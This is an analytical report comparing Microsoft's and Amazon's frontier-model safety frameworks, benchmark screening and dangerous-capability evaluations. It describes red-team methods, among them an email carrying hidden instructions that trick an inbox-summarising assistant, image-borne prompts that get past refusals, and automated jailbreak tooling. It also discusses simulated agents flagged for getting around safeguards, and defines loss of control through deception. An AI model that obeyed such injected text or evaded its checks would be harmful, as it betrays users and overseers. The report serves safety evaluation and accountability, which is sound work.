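An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, and companies use the total to measure the computing power used to train a model. The new version instead refers to laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. This widens the screening in one respect, because the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure.

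In another respect the screening has become narrower. In 2025, Microsoft's own expectations of a model's capabilities were enough to bring it into screening, whatever its size. The laws rely mainly on the computing power used in training, though the European Commission can designate a smaller model. Microsoft called the link between computing power and performance imperfect, and that link weakens as training becomes more efficient. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, Microsoft claims that its newest model was 4 to 12 times more efficient to pre-train than DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese rival. A fourfold gain would cut the training of a model from 3 × 10^25 operations to 7.5 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold, without making the model less capable.

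The missing definition may matter more. The current version still reserves the deeper assessment for "any model demonstrating frontier capabilities", but no longer defines the term. The old definition was weak too, because it compared a model with its rivals. A model that only equalled the best rival in every ability would not have qualified, even if that rival could help someone build a weapon. Without any definition, Microsoft can apply a stricter or looser standard, and outsiders can't check which it used.

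Microsoft says it dropped the six-monthly deeper assessments to align with emerging industry standards. There is a reasonable case for that, since testing an unchanged model twice a year uses experts who could be testing a new one. But a model can become more dangerous without changing. If outside researchers discovered a prompting method that doubled models' success at writing attack code, every released model would become a better hacking tool, including those Microsoft had already assessed. The six-monthly screening might catch this, but only if the method also raised scores on general benchmarks.

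The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft defines loss of control as a model undermining human control, for example by deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from its own framework the year before. In its change log, Microsoft presents the revision as a response to the two state laws and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers both risks.

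Microsoft is still researching how to test for these two capabilities and how much risk to accept. Until it decides, assessors cannot score a model High on either. A model that deceives its testers would therefore face the requirements for a High score only if it scored High on weapons, cyber or autonomy.

Microsoft relies partly on its terms of use to address manipulation. These prohibit customers from using its generative AI to intentionally misinform or manipulate people. The current customer code, the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, requires customers to comply "in good faith", which propagandists will not do.

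Microsoft has also started to write rules for the models themselves. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation in September on a code of conduct for MAI models, the company's own models, which that division builds. Such a code could eventually supply a standard for testing loss of control, since assessors need to know how a model should behave before they can measure how often it doesn't. Like OpenAI's rule against flattery, it would also need a measure and a pass mark.

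### Which benchmarks pass the 70% rule

Microsoft sets three conditions for a screening benchmark. The best models should typically score below 70% on it, it should measure an advanced general ability, and it should have enough questions to smooth out random variation in a model's answers. Microsoft does not name the benchmarks it uses, but anyone can apply the 70% rule to well-known ones.

*MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on its first reasoning model, lists the model's benchmark scores beside those that developers had reported for seven rival models by June 2026. The table shows the best score on each benchmark.

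| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score | Below 70%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99.8% | No |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 96.4% | No |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 95.2% | No |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competition programming | 93.5% | No |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 92.8% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 80.8% | No |
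| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 75.1% | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software engineering | 58.6% | Yes |

Only SWE-Bench Pro passes, and it may soon fail. The comparison leaves out stronger models released since, and a model that solved another 12% of the tasks would push the benchmark over the limit.

Microsoft AI also ran its model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a second group of benchmarks. GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over long texts, fails the rule with a score of 96%, as does BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, with 76%. Both models scored below 70% on tests of following instructions, recalling obscure facts and answering medical questions, but these are not among Microsoft's six abilities, and stronger models may score higher.

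Two benchmarks designed to be very hard do little better. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation measured Astra at 62.7% using its standard software and 99.9% using software with memory features OpenAI designed. ARC-AGI-3 therefore passes the rule only with the standard software. Microsoft tells its assessors to give a model the best available tools, so it would be odd for the company to rely on the lower figure.

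SWE-Bench Pro therefore still meets Microsoft's rule as a test of software engineering, and ARC-AGI-3 arguably does as a test of general reasoning. None of the benchmarks here meets it for science and mathematics, long documents or tool use. Microsoft may have private tests that do. If not, it has to replace its screening tests every few months or relax the rule, which the word "typically" in the rule allows.

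A benchmark on which the best models all score about 95% could still screen out weak models, since one scoring 40% is well behind and probably doesn't need the expensive tests. The 70% rule is stricter than this screening requires. But such a benchmark can't show whether a new model has moved ahead of its rivals, so Microsoft needs the rule mainly if the purpose is to find a model that has gone beyond the frontier, as its 2025 definition required.

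### Between "a few hours" and "multiple days"

The autonomy scale is the easiest to compare with published measurements because it describes tasks by how long they take a person. METR similarly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The table uses values from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and METR's later measurements.

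| Model | Time horizon | Nearest level on Microsoft's scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | Low |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | Border of Low and Medium |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Between Medium and High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | High, if two working days count as "multiple" |

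METR later corrected its method, lowering some recent values by up to 20%, which would not move GPT-5 or Opus 4.5 out of Medium.

None of the levels on Microsoft's scale describes Opus 4.6. If "a few hours" ends at about five and "multiple days" starts at two eight-hour days, models with time horizons between 5 and 16 hours fall between levels. This gap matters because models below it ship under the ordinary programme, while those above it need further review. UK AISI estimated in May 2026 that horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, successive models would cross the gap in about seven months, but Microsoft discusses changes to the framework only once a year.

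The two scales don't match exactly. METR's figure is for 50% success, while Microsoft doesn't specify how often a model must succeed. An assessor who required 80% would place every model lower. METR measures mostly software tasks, whereas the High level covers a range of general tasks and also requires the model to fix complex errors without help. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which is where the High level begins, so those measurements would be a poor guide to that level even if the scales matched perfectly.

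The Critical level has no equivalent in METR's measurements. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. Microsoft rates a model Critical only when it fully automates AI research. A model that did 90% of the work could greatly speed up the development of its successors and still be rated High.

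### What Microsoft published about MAI-Thinking-1

In the framework, Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification and information about its capabilities and the relevant evaluations. It does not specify whether it will publish the score before safeguards, after safeguards or both.

MAI-Thinking-1, announced in June 2026, was an early chance to see the promise applied. Its technical report describes the safety testing in some detail. During development, red-teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios over fifteen rounds, with 5 to 10 conversational turns per scenario, to try to get the model to break 25 kinds of policy. Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside firms also tested the model, including for cyber misuse and mental health. They found that it gave harmful answers in Yoruba, Burmese and other languages that it reliably refused to give in English, and Microsoft added training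 data to reduce the difference.

Microsoft AI also tried about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. The simplest kind worked 4.4% of the time and the most adaptive kind worked 26.8% of the time, about the same as for Anthropic's models. On questions about CBRN weapons, MAI-Thinking-1 was better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at refusing dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones.

All of this measures safeguards, but the framework's pre-safeguard score depends on capability. In its account of the independent red-teaming, Microsoft AI wrote that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift were "out of scope for this release". This doesn't rule out a separate internal assessment, but the sections on safety evaluation and red-teaming give no Low-to-Critical score for any capability. OpenAI, by contrast, published Astra's level for each of its Tracked Categories and the tests behind it. Microsoft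 could still publish the classification in the model card or elsewhere, since the framework doesn't specify where.

It is also possible that the framework did not require a deeper assessment. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in pre-training as six times the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses at each step) times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from). MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters and learned from 33.55 trillion tokens:

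6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

That is 30% below the EU's threshold, although the later reinforcement learning adds to the total and might bring the model over. California's threshold is 10^26, so the model almost certainly falls outside that law.

Even if staff did screen the model, they probably found no frontier capabilities. Microsoft AI acknowledges that it "does not lead the field", and The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) judged its benchmark results roughly equal to those of DeepSeek V3.2, an older model that anyone can download. By Microsoft's reasoning about added risk, such a model gives attackers little they don't already have. Skipping the expensive tests was probably reasonable, but a customer reading the report can't tell whether Microsoft screened the model and found nothing, or decided that the framework did not apply.

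### MAI-Base-2 and the plan to license its weights

That ambiguity will be harder to defend for Microsoft's next model, MAI-Base-2. Microsoft announced on 15 October 2026 that it had finished pre-training the model, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). The run took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used in training, so the run could have used at most 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Training runs usually achieve a third to half of the maximum, so the total was probably between 4 and 7 × 10^25. That is well above the EU's line and probably below Microsoft's old one, so in this case the new rule is clearer than the old number.

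Microsoft's old rule on intent would also have covered the model. Microsoft AI advertises jobs with "a roadmap to build the world's most powerful AI models". Microsoft AI described its goal as "Humanist Superintelligence" in a June keynote, published as *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026).

On 22 November Microsoft disclosed how good the model is, in response to a proposal from its competitor OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. A model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely options has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits and not go past them until they can better understand and monitor their models, according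 to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026).

Suleyman replied the same day with Microsoft's scores on OpenAI's test data. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-Base-2 and 0.878 for the older MAI-1 Base. A score of 0.819 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about 0.91 and reported that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics had emerged below 0.8. Suleyman said MAI-Base-2 was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

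Perplexity depends on how a developer divides text into tokens, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Suleyman's warning that companies' scores are therefore generally not directly comparable. Microsoft's and OpenAI's scores are an exception because both companies divide text the same way, though Microsoft measured its own score.

Perplexity would avoid one problem with Microsoft's screening, because it keeps falling as models improve instead of topping out at 100%. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it ignores everything after pre-training, and that OpenAI's score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During much of that period, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models rose sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes to 3.6 hours, a gain that a company screening by perplexity alone would have almost entirely missed.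 MAI-Base-2's score is therefore good evidence that it could become a frontier model, but weak evidence of what the finished version will be able to do.

Microsoft's promise on risk classification applies when the company decides on release. MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training in October, so Microsoft had not broken that promise by publishing a perplexity score instead. By the release decision, the model should have a score for each capability that has levels. If further training brings it near GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, a High score for cyber is plausible.

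The company's commercial plans would then conflict with its security rules. Exame reports that Microsoft intends to license the model's weights to trusted partners. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that in November the company presented weight licensing as a selling point for its models generally, because customers can adapt a model to their business. But for models that score High before safeguards, Microsoft's example of proper security is to limit the weights to its core researchers and its safety and security teams. A partner with the weights can retrain the model, which may remove its refusals, deliberately or by accident. If the model's rating had dropped to Medium because of those refusals, the rating would no longer be valid for the partner's copy. Microsoft treats the ability to fine-tune a model as a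 reason for a new deeper assessment, so staff should test for this before they license anything.

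## How Amazon tested Nova Premier for catastrophic risk

Krishna and colleagues tested Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable in-house model, against the company's Frontier Model Safety Framework and concluded that it was safe to release. Amazon published a verdict on all three of its thresholds, whereas Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 a year later gave no risk level for any dangerous capability. Amazon's evidence is good for the threshold on AI research and much weaker for the ones on weapons and cyberattack.

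### One threshold for each danger

Amazon sets a single Critical Capability Threshold in each of three areas. A model crosses it if it could do the following:

- **CBRN weapons:** teach a non-expert, interactively and at an expert's level, to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, with material uplift over public research and tools.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** give a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, enough uplift to discover new high-value flaws and automate attacks on them.
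- **Automated AI research and development:** replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models that pose severe risk.

These thresholds are high. OpenAI's High level in biology requires only that a model meaningfully help a novice, while Amazon's threshold requires that the novice be able to reliably finish and use the weapon. Amazon's research threshold resembles Microsoft's Critical level. OpenAI and Microsoft also have a lower level that triggers extra safeguards, but Amazon doesn't, so its framework requires no additional protection as a model approaches a threshold.

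Amazon promises to run maximal capability evaluations (its name for dangerous-capability evaluations) and then safeguards evaluations. It tests during training, before release, and before any major update that could make a released model more capable.

When a model crosses a threshold, the testers report it to the senior vice president whose team developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before release, and they review the safeguards evaluation when they decide whether to launch. Amazon reviews other results during its ordinary launch process, so a result just below a threshold does not have to reach the chief security officer.

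### The responsible-AI programme around the framework

Amazon places the framework inside its responsible-AI programme, which has eight dimensions: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. Misuse of a model for weapons would fit under safety, and misconduct by the model itself would fit under controllability.

The Premier paper lists all seven of its authors as "Amazon Nova Responsible AI". The responsible-AI team therefore carried out the catastrophic-risk assessment, with help from Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams and two outside organisations.

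Amazon used different tests for responsible-AI review and catastrophic-risk assessment. Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* describes how two other outside evaluators, PRISM Eval and ActiveFence, tested the finished model's responsible-AI controls. PRISM Eval's tool measures the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities, by counting how many attempts an attacker needs before the model produces harmful content.

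Amazon covers everyday harms in separate documents. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a service card from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains a later model's intended uses and advises customers to assess any AI service on their own content for each use.

### Weapons: what Premier knew

The weapons tests began with benchmarks. The table compares Premier's scores with those of its predecessor, Nova Pro, and a later model, Nova 2.0 Lite. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports testing Nova 2.0 Lite in the same way, and the table's last row comes entirely from that paper.

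| Benchmark | What it tests | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge of biology, 1,273 multiple-choice questions | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem | The same for chemistry, 408 questions | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Choosing the fix for an error planted in a laboratory procedure, 108 questions | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures without answer options, 800 samples | 10% | 23% | 24% |
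| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting difficult virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Premier improved most on laboratory procedures, which are closer than factual recall to what a weapon-maker would need. Krishna and colleagues call the smaller gains on the first two tests reliable but give no margin of error. The three-point gain on WMDP-Chem is about 12 questions and could be due to chance.

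These results can't be compared directly with the threshold. The threshold depends on uplift over other public tools, but the 2025 paper compares Premier only with Nova Pro. The paper also doesn't state a score that would have counted as dangerous, whereas OpenAI set such scores for Astra. Krishna and colleagues point out that Premier's scores are typical of frontier models, which generally score between 40% and 90% on such tests, a range that would include almost any modern model.

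The Virology Capabilities Test is the only one of the five for which Amazon gives a human score. Expert virologists average 22.1% on it, even with internet access, and Premier scored 30%. The 2025 paper did not include the test, and Amazon draws no conclusion from the comparison in the 2026 paper. Answering a written question is easier than doing the experiment, so the score doesn't mean that a novice with Premier could grow a virus. But it does suggest that something other than a lack of knowledge kept Premier below the threshold.

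### The 120 prompts

Nemesys Insights, the outside evaluator for weapons, then wrote or chose 120 prompts as indicators of uplift, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. Three specialists scored each of Premier's responses without knowing the others' scores or, presumably, which system wrote it.

Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the specialists had marked as ones the model definitely should not answer. The paper reports a 61% failure rate on such prompts, which implies that there were about 72 of them. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness, and 4.2 for safety risk, where a lower score is safer.

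Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely displayed" a capability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Krishna and colleagues describe the analysis as limited and exploratory. This is the least reassuring finding in the paper, and a framework with one threshold per danger handles such findings badly. Amazon's assessors only had to decide whether Premier had crossed the threshold, while under Microsoft's scale they would have had to decide whether it was Medium or High.

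The study also could not measure uplift, which under Amazon's framework requires a controlled trial of people with and without the model. Nemesys had specialists grade the model's answers, and the paper doesn't describe any novices attempting tasks. Grading can't show whether a novice could use an accurate answer or could have found it with a search engine.

Nemesys's prompts covered only biology. The paper has no results on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons apart from the multiple-choice tests, though the threshold covers all three.

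### Cyberattack: refusals mixed with inability

To assess cyberattack risk, Amazon used public question sets and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden string. Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on security knowledge but solved about the same share of the challenges.

The reasons Premier failed matter more than its score. In one challenge, it worked out how to inject commands into a Python program, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the attack. In several others, it described the right method but didn't finish. Krishna and colleagues think this was probably due to the model's safety training rather than a gap in its technical knowledge.

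If they are right, the test underestimated what Premier could do. OpenAI avoided this problem in its hardest biology tests of Astra by using a version that does not refuse. Amazon's framework also separates capability from safeguards, but its cyber tests measured both using a model with its safeguards switched on. An attacker who got past the filters would have access to a more capable model than the one Amazon scored.

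Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams ran two further tests. In one, they guided Premier through writing malware meant to escape detection. In the other, they asked it to find serious flaws in versions of open-source programs from before developers had patched them. The second test is the closest in the paper to the threshold, which concerns discovering new flaws. Krishna and colleagues do not report how many flaws Premier found or missed. They report that the model deflected or the filters activated when conversations turned to advanced methods of evasion, and that the teams judged that Premier met the requirements. Outside organisations reviewed the judgements on weapons and research, but not this one.

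### AI research: a model that could not finish the tasks

The case for the third verdict is much stronger. Amazon ran Premier as an agent on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks with a limited computing budget. Krishna and colleagues describe three of the tasks.

In the first task, Premier had to repair a language model with a deliberately corrupted embedding table (the part that turns tokens into numbers). It correctly inferred much of the damaged model's structure but submitted a file that crashed during scoring. In the second task, it had to make a training script run faster without changing the result. It identified sensible changes but ran into configuration errors. In the third task, it had to rebuild a model using only a short list of operations. It got the code to run, with roughly the same prediction error as the model it had been given.

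METR rescored Premier's submissions on six tasks by hand and found that every solution either didn't work or was materially worse than the reference. It also found no sign that refusals were hiding further ability, and judged that better prompting or modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to change its conclusion. A model that fails at individual engineering tasks is far from replacing a company's researchers, so even fairly careless elicitation would not have changed that conclusion.

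### The one test of conduct

Amazon also ran 100 simulations to test how Premier behaves. In each, one AI system generated a scenario in which several copies of Premier, with access to realistic tools, worked together or competed on a research goal. Other models judged whether the copies used tools unsafely, got around safeguards or ignored limits.

The judges flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents for review, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. They raised at least one flag in 56% of Premier's scenarios and 33% of Nova Pro's. Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's greater ability, which leads to more complex interactions and so more behaviour that a judge might flag. They add that, on review, none of the behaviour crossed the framework's critical thresholds.

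Amazon collected evidence about alignment but judged it by a standard for capability. All three thresholds describe what a model is able to do, so misconduct in the simulation could not by itself have crossed one. An agent could ignore every limit in the simulation without being able to make a weapon or automate a laboratory.

It is hard to judge how worrying the flags are, because a flag meant only that the behaviour needed review, and the paper gives no examples. METR read the logs and saw no early signs of sabotage, strategic deception or reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. But Amazon's filters were running during these trials, so METR recommended repeating some trials with the safeguards off, in case the filters had hidden signs that the model was holding back.

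### The release verdict

Krishna and colleagues state that the external reviewers agreed Premier was safe for public release with its existing safeguards. But they report a conclusion from METR only on the research threshold and one from Nemesys only on biological weapons, where Nemesys had found one necessary ingredient already present.

The verdict was probably still right. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models, conceded in June 2026 that the models "haven't been at the frontier". An attacker in 2025 could have used stronger models from other companies, so Premier probably added little danger. Amazon's paper could not make this argument because it does not compare Premier with any other company's model.

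Amazon published the paper in July 2025. The systems-analysis.ru encyclopedia entry *Nova (Amazon)* gives Premier's release date as 30 April, about ten weeks earlier. Amazon may well have finished the tests before the release, as its framework requires, but customers had the model for those weeks without the detailed results.

### What Amazon published about Nova 2.0 Lite

The January 2026 paper on Nova 2.0 Lite shows that Amazon had improved the weakest part of the Premier evaluation. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study found that the model was below the overall threshold but provided a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where it improved the scientific and technical parts of people's attack plans.

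Nemesys's prompts had left out radiological weapons, among others, in 2025. The published results don't show whether Premier, which had been on sale for months by then, would have given the same help.

Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for radiological topics, although its framework did not require it to act on a result below the threshold. It has to rely mostly on the filters. Amazon wrote in its October 2025 report to the OECD that Bedrock, the cloud service through which customers use the Nova models, does not store or review their prompts. This is good for privacy but presumably makes it harder for staff to notice someone who assembles a plan through many harmless-looking questions.

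The paper gives the study's conclusion with almost none of its results. It does not report how many participants worked without the model, what they had to do, or how large the radiological uplift was. Readers would most want to know the size of the uplift, which could mean an attack plan that is 5% better or one that is twice as good.

The cyber tests also became more realistic. With step-by-step guidance, Nova 2.0 Lite solved 7.5% more of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges than Nova Pro, which would be three challenges, and it improved mainly on the easy ones. Testers then gave it simulated company networks on Hack The Box, a training site for security professionals. They first let it work alone, then supplied extra context where it had failed, and finally had people work with it. The paper reports a marginal improvement in cloud security tests, "within 10% of human baseline", without explaining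 the calculation.

Krishna and colleagues again treat failure as a kind of safety when they describe the tests of Nova 2.0 Lite. In one puzzle, the model answered 4 bytes when the correct answer was 8, so it never reached the flag. They conclude from such failures that the model's abilities naturally suit legitimate security education. But the failures are evidence that this model has limited skill, and the next model may be more capable.

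The cyber section also defines its threshold inconsistently. At the start, the model would have to enable a non-expert to find and exploit valuable flaws. By the end, it would have to do this for "moderately skilled actors", as in the framework. The first version is harder to reach because a non-expert needs much more help.

The paper quotes METR's statement directly, which makes its basis clearer than in 2025. METR relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. It also received information to rule out severe under-elicitation, and an upper bound on how long Amazon had used the model internally before release. The length of internal use matters because a model that automates research could cause harm inside the company before any customer sees it.

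The table compares what Amazon disclosed in the two papers.

| | Nova Premier (July 2025) | Nova 2.0 Lite (January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons benchmarks | Four | Six, including one on recognising dangerous chemicals from images |
| Weapons study by Nemesys | 120 prompts on biology, with rates of refusal and scores for the answers | Nearly 800 participants and all four kinds of weapon, without figures |
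| Cyber tests by experts | Malware and flaw-finding, without figures | Simulated networks, with one unexplained figure |
| AI research | Three tasks described, METR's findings summarised | Three tasks described, METR's statement quoted |
| Conduct of agents | Flag rates for 100 simulations | No results |

Amazon did more testing for the later model but disclosed fewer of the numbers that could embarrass it. The most serious omission is the conduct results, because the share of flagged agents had nearly doubled from Nova Pro to Premier. Amazon may have the figure for the later model, since the introduction to that model's paper still lists multi-agent stress tests among the company's methods.

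### Ergo and the unrevised framework

eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reported in July that Amazon would withdraw Nova Premier on 14 September and was concentrating on a new team, Frontier Model Research. In September a spokesperson told Bloomberg that companies should release models only after thorough safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Security Debate*.

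The new team's first model, Ergo, came out on 1 December. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks on Amazon's private software-engineering test, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 55.3% and behind GPT-6 Astra at 80.8%. It scored 24.5 on FrontierML, a machine-learning benchmark, compared with 6.4 for GPT-5.5 and 42.9 for Astra. Although Amazon ran most of these tests itself, Ergo is much closer to the best models of its time than Premier seems to have been, and the gains are in skills relevant to the cyber and research thresholds.

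Much less is public about Ergo's safety. Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model* reports that Amazon assessed harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, but mentions none of the three thresholds. Amazon may have tested for them and not yet published the results, since the Premier paper also came out some weeks after that model's release.

The stakes are higher this time because Amazon released Ergo's weights. Users may fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Amazon responded to the radiological finding in Nova 2.0 Lite by improving the filters and monitoring on its own servers. Someone who runs Ergo on their own machines can run it without either, and Amazon can't recall the copies.

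Amazon wrote its framework mainly for models that it keeps on its own servers. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon promises to protect the weights against unauthorised access, so it could hardly publish them. Ergo's safety depends almost entirely on the finding that the model is below all three thresholds, and on training that withstands malicious fine-tuning. The framework lists such training among Amazon's current safeguards.

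Amazon promised to review the framework at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026. The Nova 2.0 Lite paper, published in January 2026, still used the original version. Amazon does not appear to have published a revision since, though a review does not have to lead to one. In February 2026, Microsoft added loss of control to the capabilities its framework tracks. Amazon's framework still has no threshold for how a model behaves.

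## Microsoft's cyber models as a test of product red-teaming

Amazon left its catastrophic-risk tests to its responsible-AI team. When Microsoft built its first cybersecurity model in 2026, it gave much of the equivalent work to its AI Red Team, which usually attacks the company's AI products so that developers can fix them. Cybersecurity suits this team better than biology would, because its members already know how people break into computers. If they can't measure dangerous capability in cybersecurity, they are unlikely to be able to measure it for weapons.

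### Lessons from 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool the machine-learning models of the time. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from that work.

The team starts with a harm that could happen in the real world and works back to ways of causing it. It may imitate a criminal or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. For example, a scammer might hide instructions in an email so that an assistant summarising the victim's inbox shows a malicious link. The team prefers simple attacks like this because real attackers do. In one operation, a model usually refused text requests for illegal content but often complied when testers wrote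 the instructions on a picture.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four other operations. Testers posed as people in distress while talking to a chatbot. They checked an image generator for gender bias by running each prompt 50 times and labelling the pictures by hand. They found that an outdated component could let attackers reach a video service's internal systems. They also connected a jailbroken model to speech software to create an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

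The AI scammer comes closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. The team showed that someone could build such a system, but doesn't report how many people it would fool or whether it would fool more people than a human scammer would.

Much of this work now uses PyRIT, a free tool the team built. A tester sets a goal, and PyRIT generates many versions of a request, disguises them with encodings, spreads an attack over several turns of conversation and has another model grade the replies. It can use an uncensored version of a powerful model to write the attacks. A model's answers vary, so testers can repeat an attack many times to measure how often it works.

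The team has noted limits to this kind of testing. Automated graders are good at spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN weapons, where the team has had to bring in experts. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues also listed how to test for dangerous capabilities, such as persuasion, deception and self-replication, as an open question. Microsoft published a framework that depends on dangerous-capability evaluations the next month.

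### The four-part assessment of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash on 27 July 2026. It runs inside MDASH, a Microsoft system in which many AI agents look for flaws in a customer's code, check that the flaws are real and write patches. An attacker could use the same skills. According to the model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), Microsoft trained the model to patch bugs but not to deploy malware, and to forget material that could help with weapons, violence or harm to children. Only customers approved by Microsoft can use the model.

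The model is small, with 137 billion parameters, of which it uses 5 billion at each step. Bullwinkel and colleagues had advised that a small model probably has only rudimentary knowledge of cybersecurity and weapons and may not need testing for them. That saves time with general models, but it would be a poor rule for a model that a company has trained specifically for security work. Microsoft did test this one. Once training was complete, the AI Red Team ran a four-part assessment:

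1. It ran benchmarks on malware generation, finding flaws in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits (working attacks on a flaw) and carrying out long tasks, all on a network with no internet access.
2. It used PyRIT to attack the safeguards automatically, with a system that drew on more than one million multi-turn jailbreak conversations.
3. Microsoft's security experts tested the model by hand. They tried to elicit its abilities and put it into realistic workflows alongside people, to see whether several harmless-looking outputs could add up to an attack.
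4. An outside reviewer, whom Microsoft does not name, did a separate assessment.

This plan resembles a catastrophic-risk assessment, but Microsoft published little of what the tests found. It gave success rates for its jailbreak tests when it released MAI-Thinking-1 a month earlier, but it gives none for the cyber model, so the million conversations are hard to interpret. If 200 in a million attacks had worked, the rate would be only 0.02%, but a persistent criminal would have 200 working attacks to find. The automated system also evaluated its own attacks, and the team had found automated graders less reliable in this field.

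Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Microsoft doesn't present it that way, since it also ran benchmarks and restricted who can use the model. But a customer who learns how many attacks the testers used, and not how many worked, can't tell how well the model resisted them.

The outside reviewer reported "no critical-severity findings". Security testers normally grade each flaw by severity, so the reviewer probably meant that no single flaw reached the top grade. In that case, the reviewer could still have found serious flaws, and the finding isn't a rating of the model as a whole. Microsoft does not rate the model on its framework's scale from Low to Critical. It may have decided that such a small model showed no frontier capabilities and so needed no rating, but the card does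 not include that explanation.

### What the benchmark scores measure

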